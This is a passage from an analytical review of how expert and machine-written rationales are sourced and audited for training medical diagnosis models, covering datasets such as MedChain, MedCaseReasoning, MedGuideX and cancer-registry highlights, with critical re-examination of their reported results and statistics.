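DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, then answered the seven questions for each of 10,068 X-rays and wrote a sentence or so of reasoning for each answer. It was given the radiologist's original written report but not the image. One board-certified physician reviewed the resulting 70,476 entries, which would take nearly 200 hours at ten seconds each. Fan and colleagues don't report how many entries the physician corrected.

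Most of these X-rays needed little explanation, because about 67% had the diagnosis "normal". If the first answer is that nothing is abnormal, the next five questions don't apply, and the chain amounts to two statements that the X-ray is normal.

The same imbalance affects the results. Fan and colleagues trained six existing image models with and without the intermediate steps, and the steps raised accuracy on the final diagnosis by 3.8 to 9.3 percentage points. The best of the six, BiomedCLIP, went from 69.3% to 73.1%, but a program that called every X-ray normal would score 67.1%. BiomedCLIP's sensitivity, the share of true cases of a condition that a model finds, rose only from 19.4% to 21.7%.

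A test on a separate collection of 985 X-rays is more convincing. Each X-ray showed one of eight conditions, so a model couldn't gain by answering "normal". All six models scored 5.2 to 7.3 points higher when trained with the steps, though the best reached only 39.4%.

These models learned to predict the answers to the seven questions, not to write the reasoning. The gains therefore support using intermediate labels but are weak evidence for written rationales.

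Fan and colleagues also built a model with a memory that carries information from each step to the next. It diagnosed 78.3% of the test X-rays correctly. Its accuracy fell to 65.5% without the memory and to 72.1% without the text of the questions. These ablations, in which researchers remove one part to see what it contributed, show that both parts improve the network's accuracy. All of them kept the same seven steps, so they don't test the clinicians' design. Testing it would require training the same network on steps in a different order, or on steps that a model had devised.

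On 200 cases, this model also did better than clinicians at diagnosis (79.8% to 73.1%) and at detecting an abnormality (88.5% to 72.1%). The clinicians did better at judging effects on nearby structures (91.0% to 75.2%). DeepSeek-R1 produced the reference answers from the radiology reports. The model had trained on about 7,000 X-rays labeled the same way, which may explain some of its lead.

### MedChain: explanations of a known answer

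In the most recent of these projects, models wrote the rationales and a medical expert saw them only after they were finished. *Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks in which a model compares several medical images and draws a box around a target, such as a nodule that has appeared since the last scan. Existing training data included the correct boxes but no reasons. The paper's collection, MedChain, adds 182,573 rationales. At ten minutes each, a clinician would need about 30,000 hours to write them.

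One model described the images. A larger one, Qwen3.5-397B, then received the images, the question and the correct box, and wrote an explanation of why the box was right. It was instructed to write as if it didn't know the answer, to include one or two moments of self-questioning, and never to mention that it had received the box. The hesitations are therefore stylistic, and Dukre and colleagues acknowledge that each rationale explains a known answer rather than recording a search for it.

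Training on the rationales still improved performance, measured as the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 71.4% after training on boxes alone and 75.0% after training on rationales and boxes. The gain was about 15 or 16 points on tasks about what has changed between two images. Scores fell by 2 to 3 points on three other tasks, which mostly involve matching a region by its appearance or description. The two training runs also differed in batch size and in how the team chose the final checkpoint, so the rationales may not account for all of the improvement.

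Dukre and colleagues then interfered with the trained model's reasoning. Overlap fell from 75.0% to 72.0% when they made the model answer without reasoning, and to 62.8% when they replaced its reasoning with a rationale from a different task. Unsuitable reasoning lowered overlap more than no reasoning did, which is a practical reason to care whether the rationales in a training set are right.

### What one reviewer's approval can establish

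Dukre and colleagues had one medical expert review 2,000 of the rationales for clinical plausibility, consistency with the images and task, and agreement with the target. The expert accepted 1,965, or 98.25%. The other 35 had minor to moderate errors of reasoning, but all had the correct box because the pipeline had already discarded every output whose box didn't match. Filtering by answer can therefore let through rationales with faulty reasoning.

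The 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from 97.6% to 98.7%. If the 2,000 were a random sample, the same expert would probably reject between about 2,300 and 4,400 of the full 182,573. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for whether the expert's judgments were correct. A larger sample would narrow it without making those judgments more accurate.

Suppose the expert never rejected a sound rationale but missed some of the flawed ones. The true number of flawed rationales then depends on the share that the expert caught:

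| Share of flawed rationales caught | Flawed share of the collection | Flawed rationales |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.75% | about 3,200 |
| Half | 3.5% | about 6,400 |
| One in five | 8.75% | about 16,000 |
| One in ten | 17.5% | about 32,000 |

Mistaken rejections would push the estimate the other way. If the expert was too strict, fewer than 35 of the sample were really flawed.

It is quite possible that the MedChain expert caught only a small share of the errors. The rationales are fluent and reach the right answer, and a model wrote them to make that answer look justified. A reviewer has to notice a false statement in an argument whose conclusion is true, as in GPT-4's account of the rib muscle. The images also come from ten kinds of scan, and few physicians are equally expert in all of them. Physicians found faults in 137 of the 211 machine-written drafts for *DDx-TRACE*, compared with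 35 in 2,000 for MedChain. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the *DDx-TRACE* drafts were more elaborate and the physicians' job was to correct them rather than accept or reject them. Still, the gap is large enough to raise the question of how closely the MedChain expert read.

The acceptance rate is reasonable evidence that gross errors are uncommon, because a competent reader would have noticed if a quarter of the rationales had described the wrong organ. However, it is poor evidence about subtle errors.

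Developers could measure the catch rate directly by planting rationales with known errors in the sample and counting how many the expert finds. A second reader would also help, even on part of the sample. Suppose one reader flags 35 rationales, another flags 40, and 20 appear on both lists. If the two work independently and reject no sound rationales, the estimated number of flawed rationales is 35 × 40 / 20 = 70. The true number would be higher if both readers tend to miss the same flaws.

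None of this can be done for MedChain after the fact, because Dukre and colleagues kept only the audit's totals. They kept no record of the expert's specialty or the types of error, and they caution against treating the audit as validation by several specialists.

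## MedCaseReasoning: taking explanations from published case reports

Physicians have been explaining their diagnoses in published case reports for more than a century. A report describes one patient, usually with a rare or puzzling disease, and often discusses why its authors chose one diagnosis over others. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took its rationales from these reports instead of asking clinicians to write new ones. The resulting dataset has 14,489 cases with the reasons behind each diagnosis, about 76 times as many as the 191 expert explanations used for AMIE.

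### From 98,994 reports to 14,489 cases

The reports came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, which held 98,994 suitable ones from January 2005 to April 2025. Wu and colleagues narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They kept the 28,313 reports that contain the word "differential". A differential diagnosis is a list of diseases that could explain a patient's condition, and authors who discuss one usually give reasons for choosing among them.
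2. OpenAI's o4-mini turned each report into a teaching case with three parts: the facts known before the diagnosis, a numbered list of reasons, and the diagnosis. Each reason pairs a short summary with a quotation from the article.
3. The same model graded the reports on criteria that clinicians had developed. The researchers dropped those with major gaps in the patient's details, fewer than two plausible alternatives or no stated diagnosis, which left 19,428.
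4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each case with its article, looking for invented facts, spoilers and diagnoses that a reader couldn't work out. Removing every flagged case left 14,489.

MedCaseReasoning has 13,092 training cases and 897 test cases. The test cases scored highly for clear reasoning and for requiring several findings to reach the diagnosis.

Four board-certified physicians then checked 100 random cases, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each case. They found no invented details in 98% of the cases, and in 92% they considered the diagnosis faithful to the article and reasonable to infer from the facts. The reasoning was faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93% (confidence interval 88% to 98%), which suggests that between about 300 and 1,700 of the 14,489 cases have faulty reasoning. Checking all of them at the same pace would take 2,400 to 4,800 hours.

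The physicians were mainly judging the extraction. If a report's authors had reasoned badly, a faithful copy of their argument could still pass.

One example that Wu and colleagues print probably should have failed, because the pipeline's rules forbid reasons that depend on withheld findings. A 47-year-old woman has a small breast mass, and a needle biopsy shows ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer. The facts end with her decision to have the breast removed. The reference diagnosis is sebaceous carcinoma, a rare tumor whose cells resemble those of oil glands, and the first reason given is that such cells distinguish it from ordinary breast cancer. But the facts don't mention these cells, which pathologists presumably found after the surgery. A model trained on this case learns to name a diagnosis without evidence for it.

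### Why each model joined its own reasons

Supervised fine-tuning on these cases required continuous prose, so Wu and colleagues gave a model each case with its diagnosis and list of reasons, and had it combine the reasons into a single passage. They told it to use every reason, add none of its own and keep the quoted wording where possible. For a patient with abscesses in both Bartholin's glands, near the opening of the vagina, the result has three sentences: a benign tumor is unlikely because such tumors are usually solid and rarely infected, the scans rule out a type of groin cyst, and there is fluid at the site of the glands.

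Wu and colleagues had each model stitch together the text it would later train on, so that it could add only information it had already learned. A strong model might have added its own medical knowledge to the text, and any improvement after training could then have come from that model rather than from the physicians.

This precaution doesn't cover the earlier steps, in which the stronger o4-mini selected the passages that counted as reasons and summarized each one. The quotations limit how far the summaries can stray, but the training text is still a model's selection and summary of physicians' reasoning.

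### Reasoning recall

Wu and colleagues scored explanations by reasoning recall. If the report for case *i* gives $n_i$ reasons and the model's explanation contains $m_i$ of them, recall over *N* cases is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{m_1}{n_1} + \frac{m_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{m_N}{n_N}\right).$$

Each case counts equally, whether it has two reasons or ten. MedCaseReasoning didn't measure precision, the share of the model's reasons that also appear in the report, because a report may leave out sound reasons. The judge was o4-mini, and a physician who checked 89 of its decisions agreed with 84.

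One test case shows how the score works. A patient with Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body, has had a liver transplant, takes the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus and develops psychosis. The diagnosis is schizophrenia, and the report gives three reasons for excluding other causes:

1. Wilson disease has not come back, because there is no sign of copper buildup or abnormal copper metabolism.
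2. Tacrolimus is not to blame, because its level in the blood had not risen before the psychosis began, and the psychosis continued after the level fell.
3. There is no evidence of substance use or another medical condition that could explain the symptoms.

Before training, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B gave only the first of the three reasons, a recall of one third, and answered "post-liver-transplant psychosis". After training, it covered all three and answered schizophrenia.

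The improved explanation also contains a mistake that recall does not measure. The trained model raises the possibility that the patient has stopped taking the anti-rejection drugs and is rejecting the liver, then rules it out because tacrolimus levels were low. But a patient who had stopped taking the drug would be expected to have low levels. The model had learned to rule out alternatives one by one, but here the evidence it cited supported the alternative it ruled out.

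### Results after training

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and MedReason-8B, a version of LLaMA that other researchers had already trained on machine-written medical reasoning. They tested the models on the 897 cases and on the 302 cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that McDuff and colleagues had used for AMIE. The table shows each score before and after fine-tuning. In the rows for ten attempts, a model gets credit if any of its ten answers is right.

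| Measure | MedReason-8B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning recall | 40.7% → 52.2% | 45.1% → 48.5% | 32.4% → 48.6% |
| Accuracy, one attempt | 24.8% → 30.3% | 16.1% → 27.8% | 17.4% → 24.9% |
| Accuracy, ten attempts | 38.2% → 50.1% | 33.2% → 47.9% | 28.7% → 42.5% |
| NEJM, one attempt | 16.9% → 17.9% | 7.0% → 16.9% | 7.0% → 12.9% |
| NEJM, ten attempts | 29.5% → 34.8% | 21.2% → 30.8% | 12.3% → 25.2% |

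The relative gains in ten-attempt accuracy on the 897 cases are 31.2%, 44.3% and 48.1%, an average of about 41%. For recall they are 28.3%, 7.5% and 50.0%, an average of about 29%. The abstract swaps these averages, with 29% for accuracy and 41% for recall, and the error remains in the version that Wu and colleagues posted on May 20, 2025. Ten-attempt accuracy rose by an average of about 13 percentage points.

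After training, MedReason-8B scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open model, with ten attempts (50.1% to 48.0%). But DeepSeek-R1 scored higher with a single attempt (32.0%) and much higher on the NEJM cases (43.7% with ten attempts).

MedReason-8B was trained from the same LLaMA model on machine-written rationales, so it allows a rough comparison. On a single attempt at the NEJM cases, LLaMA scored 16.9% after training on the case reports, and MedReason-8B scored the same before training on them. LLaMA trained on case reports did clearly better only on the 897 test cases, which came from the same pipeline as its training data. The two training sets differ in size and content, so this is weak evidence about who should write rationales, but it gives no sign that physicians' reasons generalized better.

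Some of the rise in recall may come from how Wu and colleagues chose which explanations to score. For each case, they scored the explanation from a randomly chosen correct answer among the ten, or from a wrong answer if all ten were wrong. As a model solves more cases, more of the scored explanations come from correct answers, and these explanations probably contain more of the report's reasons. Suppose recall is 30 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The share of cases that LLaMA solved at least once rose by 14.7 points, so its recall would have risen by 0.147 × 30 = 4.4 points even if its explanations for correct and wrong answers had stayed the same. The actual rise was 3.4 points. The other two models' gains are too large for this to explain, but longer explanations may have contributed, since recall was closely correlated with length across models.

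### Diagnoses without explanations

The results don't show how much the physicians' reasons contributed, because Wu and colleagues compared the trained models only with untrained ones. They didn't report results for a model trained on the same 13,092 cases with the diagnoses but not the reasons. Such a model could also learn which diseases turn up in case reports and how specific an answer should be.

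Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026) later ran this comparison in *From Answers to Arguments*. They trained four models on MedCaseReasoning, once with only the diagnoses and once with the rationales as well. Their accuracy score is a judge model's average rating on a scale from 0 to 100, so a nearly correct diagnosis earns partial credit.

| Model | Untrained, asked to reason | Trained on diagnoses | Trained on rationales and diagnoses |
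|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.7 | 31.7 | 32.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25.7 | 31.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.5 | 28.2 | 28.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.5 | 28.1 | 28.3 |

Nearly all the gain came from the diagnoses. The rationales added at most 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. If the same holds for the original experiment, most of the improvement in accuracy Wu and colleagues found would have occurred without the rationales.

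The Qwen and LLaMA models of similar size score within 0.1 points of each other in every row of the published results. This is unusual for different model families and is a reason to want a second experiment. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the fine-tuned Qwen and LLaMA models were about three points apart on a single attempt.

The effect of the rationales on reasoning quality is less clear. The judge model scored each model's reasoning about three points out of 100 lower after training on rationales than after training on diagnoses alone. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the extracted rationales are noisy and encourage superficial imitation. Their scoring scheme may also contribute, because it rewards elements that case reports often lack, such as a statement of uncertainty. Clinicians who rated 50 cases preferred the model trained on rationales to an untrained model with a detailed prompt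 (54.5 to 51.5), whereas the judge ranked the untrained model higher. The clinicians didn't rate the model trained only on diagnoses.

### Rare diseases and explanations written with hindsight

Authors and journals favor unusual cases, so case reports give a distorted picture of how common diseases are. Suppose two diseases can both explain a patient's fever and rash. In a clinic, the rare one accounts for 1 in 100 such patients, but in case reports it accounts for 80 in 100. A blood test then gives a result that is ten times as likely in the rare disease. The odds of the rare disease are

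$$\frac{1}{99} \times 10 \approx 0.1 \text{ in the clinic}, \qquad \frac{80}{20} \times 10 = 40 \text{ in case reports}.$$

These correspond to probabilities of about 9% and 98%. A model that had learned disease frequencies from case reports would assign near certainty to a disease that the patient probably doesn't have. Testing on the NEJM cases wouldn't reveal this fault, because they also overrepresent rare diseases and unusual presentations.

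Case reports are also written in hindsight, by authors who already know the diagnosis. They can leave out diagnoses they wrongly favored and tests that didn't help, and pick the findings that turned out to matter. A model trained on these reports learns from arguments that always end in the right diagnosis. It may then write with the same assurance about a new patient whose diagnosis isn't yet known.

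Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, measured an extreme form of this problem. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model 18,388 patient histories from case reports, along with the correct diagnoses, and had it explain each diagnosis. They told it to save the diagnosis for the end, but its explanations often included remarks such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". They then trained a smaller model on the explanations and tested it on 2,000 new cases without the diagnoses.

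The small model's output presented a diagnosis as the known "ground truth" in 678 of the 2,000 cases (33.9%). In 604 of these, the supposed ground truth was made up and named the wrong disease. The model gave that wrong disease as its final answer in about 450 cases, or 22% of the total.

Singh and colleagues also trained a version on the same explanations with the telltale phrases deleted. It almost never claimed to know the answer, and its accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 17.2% for the unfiltered version. On the 604 cases where the unfiltered model had invented a wrong answer, accuracy rose from 2.7% to 10.6%. Some of these cases were probably hard anyway, which would explain why the filter didn't help more.

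The 33.9% figure doesn't apply to MedCaseReasoning, because physicians don't write "the ground truth is" in case reports. But their explanations can have the same underlying fault, which is relying on something that the reader of the case couldn't know, such as the appearance of the cells in the breast tumor example. A filter for set phrases would miss that sentence because it looks like ordinary medical reasoning.

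A standard search program that found the training case with the most similar vocabulary and copied its diagnosis was right 39.4% of the time, more often than any of the models in this study. Reports on the same rare disease share distinctive symptoms, gene names and syndrome names, so a model can raise its score on such cases by learning which words go with which disease, with little need for reasoning.

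### Dr. CaBot: expert cases as examples

The NEJM cases come from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital, where a physician works through a difficult case in front of colleagues. The physician traditionally doesn't know the diagnosis in advance, though some do. The published discussions should therefore be less influenced by hindsight than ordinary case reports.

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, use these discussions in prompts. Their system, Dr. CaBot, selects the two most relevant of more than 6,000 earlier cases and gives them as examples to a general-purpose reasoning model such as OpenAI's o3. The model then searches about 1.6 million research abstracts up to 25 times before it writes its own discussion, with citations.

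Five internists read 62 discussions of 31 cases, half by Dr. CaBot and half by the original physicians, and tried to tell which were which. They were right about 16, or 26%. They would have been right about half the time by guessing, and a result this far below 50% is very unlikely to be chance. The internists evidently noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because they expected the more polished text to be human. Buckley and colleagues instead conclude that physicians couldn't distinguish the two. The internists also rated Dr. CaBot's discussions higher on all four measures of quality, including the justification for each diagnosis.

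The same group built CPC-Bench, a benchmark with 47,648 questions in ten tasks, based on 7,102 of the conferences. Dr. CaBot answered 81% of the text-only questions correctly, and o3 alone answered 76%. Part of this lead must come from the literature search, because Dr. CaBot succeeded on 54% of the questions that ask for the source of a medical claim, compared with 27% for o3. Dr. CaBot adds both the search and the expert cases to o3, so the comparison can't show how much the experts' reasoning helped.

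Dr. CaBot did less well on unedited patient cases. Buckley and colleagues gave it referral letters for people with undiagnosed illnesses. Its first choice was correct for six of 26 patients whose letters didn't mention the eventual diagnosis.

### MedGuideX: guidelines as programs

Clinical guidelines are another large body of existing expert text. They come closer to consensus than case reports do, because a committee usually has to agree on them. They are also written in forward order, from a patient's condition to a recommendation. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned recommendations from 841 American guideline documents into 2,793 short computer programs. Each program takes facts about a patient, such as age and kidney function, checks them against the guideline's conditions and returns the recommended decision.

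Running the programs on invented patients produced two kinds of questions. About 5,000 ask what the guideline recommends. Another 5,000 change one fact and ask how the recommendation changes. For the adrenal patient, such a question might ask whether he would still need an alpha-blocker if his metanephrines were normal. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the explanations, following the path the program took. The researchers kept only changes that altered the recommendation, so the model trained on these questions got no practice recognizing changes that make no difference.

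They trained Qwen3.5-9B on this material, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to 41.4% on the MedCaseReasoning test and from 73.2% to 80.1% on MedQA. Training on the raw text of the guidelines instead lowered both scores, so converting the text into questions with checked answers clearly mattered. The team chose its final checkpoint partly by performance on MedCaseReasoning validation cases, which may have slightly inflated the gain on that test.

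MedGuideX's reasoning recall was 62.8%, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5, even though GPT-5 diagnosed more of the cases correctly (55.0%). Shen and colleagues don't report recall for the original Qwen model, so it's unclear how much of the 62.8% is due to the guidelines.

They also had two physicians compare explanations by MedGuideX and GPT-5 for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. The physicians didn't know which model had written which explanation. Each judged 20 cases, which makes 40 judgments per question. Shen and colleagues report only percentages with ties left out, but these fit just one set of counts:

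| Quality | Preferred MedGuideX | Preferred GPT-5 | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the evidence | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Complete | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clear | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The advantage in completeness is large and consistent with the higher recall. The advantage in faithfulness is weaker than the published 85% suggests, because the physicians saw no difference in half of the judgments. The comparison also covers only cases that both models got right, so it leaves out explanations for wrong diagnoses, which are the most likely to mislead.

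### OpenMedReason: reasons from figures and captions

Research articles also explain medical images, in captions and in the passages that discuss each figure. *OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used this text to build about 196,000 questions about images, with explanations. It combined these with 254,000 items from existing collections, for which GPT-5-mini wrote the explanations.

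In the part based on articles, a medical model drafted each explanation from the image, the article's text, the question and the correct answer, so the human text is a source for the rationale rather than the rationale itself. GPT-5-mini then removed unsupported claims and rewrote the draft in a fixed order: what the image shows, what that means medically, and why the answer follows. Using the article's text should keep out invented findings, but the explanations are still written with hindsight. An internist reviewed 100 random items and found every answer correct and every explanation faithful to its source. Even if the internist missed nothing, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3% because the sample was small.

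Baghbanzadeh and colleagues tested what the articles added by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, with and without them.

| Training data | Four familiar tests | Two unfamiliar tests | The project's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 29.0% | 47.1% |
| Existing collections only | 66.4% | 29.8% | 48.2% |
| Existing collections and articles | 67.4% | 32.3% | 77.4% |

Adding the articles to the training data raised accuracy by 1.0 point on the familiar tests, whose training questions were already in the mix, and by 2.5 points on the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy rose 29 points on the project's own test, probably largely because the same pipeline produced both the test questions and the training questions. That test also inflates the headline result, an average relative gain of 20% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The average relative gain on the other six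 tests is about 14%. The articles contributed new images and questions as well as explanations, so even the 2.5-point gain can't be credited to the explanations alone.

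## Rationales or more labels: tests on cancer reports and chest X-rays

An expert can spend an hour explaining answers already in a dataset or labeling new cases with only an answer, such as the organ where a cancer began. Few experiments show which is the better use of the hour. Wu and colleagues, for example, did not train a model on the MedCaseReasoning diagnoses alone.

In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko worked with movie reviews in which people had marked the phrases that justified a positive or negative label. According to the survey *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023), these phrases significantly improved a text classifier, and the three researchers suggested that such phrases might be more useful than additional examples.

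### Cancer reports: highlights against new reports

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, using pathology reports from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah. Software assigned each report a code for the organ where the cancer began, and specialists checked about 10% of the reports it coded with enough confidence. When they disagreed with the software, they entered the correct site and highlighted the words that supported it, which produced the study's 99,125 highlights.

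Highlights average 14 words, about 4% of a report. They are a limited kind of rationale because they show where the evidence is but not why it matters. In the adrenal question, a specialist might highlight "raised metanephrines" and write nothing about alpha receptors or the danger of surgery.

The researchers trained two versions of Clinical Longformer, a fairly small model that assigns each report to one of 69 sites but doesn't generate text. The baseline version is the standard model, and the phrase version adds a component that weighs phrases as well as single words. Each highlight became a separate training example with the same label as its report.

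They measured accuracy and macro F1. For each site *c*, precision $P_c$ is the share of the reports assigned to that site that belong there, and recall $R_c$ is the share of the site's reports that the model finds. Macro F1 combines the two for each site and averages the results over all *C* sites:

$$F_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c + R_c}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} F_c$$

Breast cancer makes up 26% of the test reports, so it weighs heavily in accuracy, but macro F1 gives it the same weight as any other site. A model that stopped recognizing a site with ten test reports would lose about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy and up to 1.4 points of macro F1.

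All the models took the same test of 22,012 reports.

| Training data | Baseline accuracy | Baseline macro F1 | Phrase version accuracy | Phrase version macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| The same, with 96,679 highlights | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| The same, with 96,679 new labeled reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Adding new reports improved every measure more than adding highlights did. With the baseline model, highlights led to about 66 more correctly classified test reports, and new reports led to about 396 more. The difference was smaller with the phrase version, where highlights produced half the accuracy gain that new reports did and about 70% of the macro F1 gain.

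One would expect this, because the new reports contain roughly 40 times as much text, all of it about tumors that were not in the original training set. A highlight repeats words the model has already seen under the same label and adds only a hint about which words matter. With 87,000 reports, the model can learn most of that without the hint. Pathology reports evidently also contain other clues to the site, since accuracy barely changed when the researchers deleted the highlighted words and trained on what was left. It fell from 0.885 to 0.881 in the baseline model and stayed at 0.900 in the phrase version.

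However, the new reports may have had advantages that have little to do with labeling. All 87,252 original training reports came from the specialists' corrections, while about nine in ten test reports came from the registries' general pool. New Jersey supplied 83% of the original training reports but only 49% of the test reports. The new reports probably came from the general pool too, which would have made the training data more like the test data.

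The baseline model scored zero on thyroid cancer despite training on 1,500 thyroid reports, which adds to the uncertainty. It scored 0.816 on prostate cancer with only slightly more reports. Thyroid reports make up 2.4% of the test, so fixing this failure alone could account for the whole 1.8-point gain in accuracy from new reports.

The published margins for macro F1, about 0.007 either way, are also too narrow. They are calculated as if the score were a simple percentage of 22,012 reports, but it is an average over sites, and several sites have fewer than ten test reports. The 0.8-point gap between highlights and new reports in the phrase version could therefore be due to chance.

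The study also may not have made the best use of the highlights. In a preliminary run, the team used them to control which text an added attention layer could use. That model reached a macro F1 of 0.573, compared with 0.562 for the baseline model trained with highlights as separate examples. The added layer itself may explain the difference, since the phrase version scored 0.582 in the same run without any highlights.

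### Choosing highlights by sufficiency

People's highlights vary in whether they contain enough information for a model to use, as Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, found outside medicine. Metzner and colleagues therefore tried to keep only the better ones. They used a measure called sufficiency, which compares the model's confidence in its answer when it reads the full report *x* with its confidence when it reads only the highlighted words *r*:

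$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the site the model picks from the full report. If the model gives "breast" a probability of 0.95 from the full report and 0.80 from the highlight, sufficiency is 0.85.

Dropping the 2,503 highlights that scored 0.2 or less raised macro F1 from 0.571 to 0.586 in the baseline model and from 0.617 to 0.620 in the phrase version. A stricter cutoff of 0.817 removed 15,729 highlights and gave a macro F1 of 0.580 in the baseline model and 0.610 in the phrase version, which was lower than the phrase version's 0.617 with no filter.

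One possible reason is that the formula uses the model's own answer rather than the correct one. Suppose the model wrongly classifies a report as lung cancer with a probability of 0.90, and the specialist has highlighted words that point to the breast. From those words alone, the model gives "lung" a probability of 0.05, so sufficiency is 0.15 and the filter discards the highlight. Highlights like this are the most useful for correcting a model, and the ones in this dataset exist because earlier software had made mistakes.

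### A small number of highlights

Highlights are expensive, so the researchers also tested using only a few of them. They kept all 87,252 reports and added at most 1,000 randomly chosen highlights for each of ten common cancer sites.

| Highlights added per site | Baseline accuracy | Baseline macro F1 | Phrase version accuracy | Phrase version macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
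| 100 | 0.884 | 0.555 | 0.898 | 0.583 |
| 500 | 0.886 | 0.568 | 0.900 | 0.589 |
| 1,000 | 0.884 | 0.570 | 0.898 | 0.590 |

Accuracy barely changed, and macro F1 in the phrase version fell each time. Filtering by sufficiency did not prevent the fall. Results for single sites were erratic. The baseline model's F1 score for kidney cancer rose from 0.521 without highlights to 0.554 with 500, then fell to 0.432 with 1,000.

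Metzner and colleagues suggest that a small set of highlights may act as noise, because a passage of a few words looks very different from a full report. They call this a low-resource test, but only the highlights were scarce, not the labeled reports. Highlights might help more in a registry that has only a few hundred labeled reports, which the experiment did not test.

### What an hour buys

Metzner and colleagues advise anyone who wants accuracy to label more reports. But their comparison matches the number of items, not the hours of work, and the time a highlight takes depends heavily on when the specialist makes it.

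Suppose that reading and labeling a report takes two minutes, and marking the decisive words takes another 15 seconds. A specialist who returns to an old report has to read it again, so highlighting it takes slightly longer than labeling a new one and improves the model less. A specialist who is already reading can label 30 reports in an hour, or label and highlight about 27, giving up three reports for 27 highlights. Judging by the gains in accuracy, one highlight was worth about a sixth of a new report to the baseline model and half of one to the phrase version. The 27 highlights would therefore be worth between four and 13 new reports, more than the three given up. By the baseline model's macro F1, they would be worth only about two and a half.

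The times are invented, and the calculation assumes that gains grow in proportion to the number of items. But it shows why Metzner and colleagues can recommend new reports over highlights and still agree with Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko that the best return comes from collecting the label and highlight together.

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared highlighting with labeling by the time each takes, using ordinary text such as movie reviews. They trained models to focus on the words that people had highlighted. This had little effect on performance on new examples from the same source, but an hour of highlighting improved performance on text from other sources more than an hour of labeling did.

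Models trained on short movie reviews were about 94% accurate on other short reviews, with or without highlights. On a separate collection of long reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 89.8% to 96.2% with one of the better of 18 training methods, but lowered it to 74.7% with the worst. When Joshi and colleagues replaced the highlights with a general list of emotional words, the method that had reached 96.2% still reached 94.3%, so some of the benefit is available without highlighting each example.

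Highlights can help with unfamiliar text because they steer a model away from clues that work only in its training data, such as one hospital's standard phrases. The cancer study tested its models on reports from the same three registries as the training reports, so it could have missed this benefit. A test on reports from a fourth state would have been more informative.

### Chest X-rays: four kinds of training text

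Highlights are among the simplest explanations. *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (Berger, Bergau and colleagues, 2025) compared more detailed ones by fine-tuning two small models on 2,000 chest X-rays. MedGemma-4B had already been trained on a lot of medical material, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B is a general-purpose model. Each model had to list which of 14 labels, such as pneumonia or "no finding", applied to an X-ray.

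Google's Gemini 2.5, not a clinician, wrote the rationales. It was given the correct labels and told to write as if it were reasoning independently. Doctors in Germany and Australia helped design the material, and radiologists in Bonn reviewed examples for 100 of the X-rays while the team refined the instructions. The study therefore can't estimate the value of an hour of an expert's time, but it does include a comparison with labels alone, which is often missing.

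The researchers tried four kinds of training text: the labels alone, a brief analysis followed by the labels, a free narrative, and a fixed sequence of 12 steps modeled on radiologists' practice. They tested the resulting models on 500 other X-rays from the same collection. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common findings dominate it, while macro F1 again gives each finding equal weight. The table also counts unreadable outputs, which were so badly formatted that a program could not read the labels.

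| Model and training text | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, labels only | 0.461 | 0.241 | 0% |
| MedGemma, brief reasoning | 0.415 | 0.253 | 3.2% |
| MedGemma, free narrative | 0.376 | 0.180 | 21.0% |
| MedGemma, twelve steps | 0.293 | 0.139 | 0.4% |
| Qwen, labels only | 0.249 | 0.080 | 0% |
| Qwen, brief reasoning | 0.200 | 0.131 | 5.6% |
| Qwen, free narrative | 0.264 | 0.075 | 17.0% |
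| Qwen, twelve steps | 0.371 | 0.208 | 0.2% |

The twelve steps were the best training text for Qwen and the worst for MedGemma. For MedGemma, bare labels gave the best micro F1 and brief reasoning the best macro F1. (The paper's conclusion credits the 0.253 to bare labels, but its results table assigns it to brief reasoning.)

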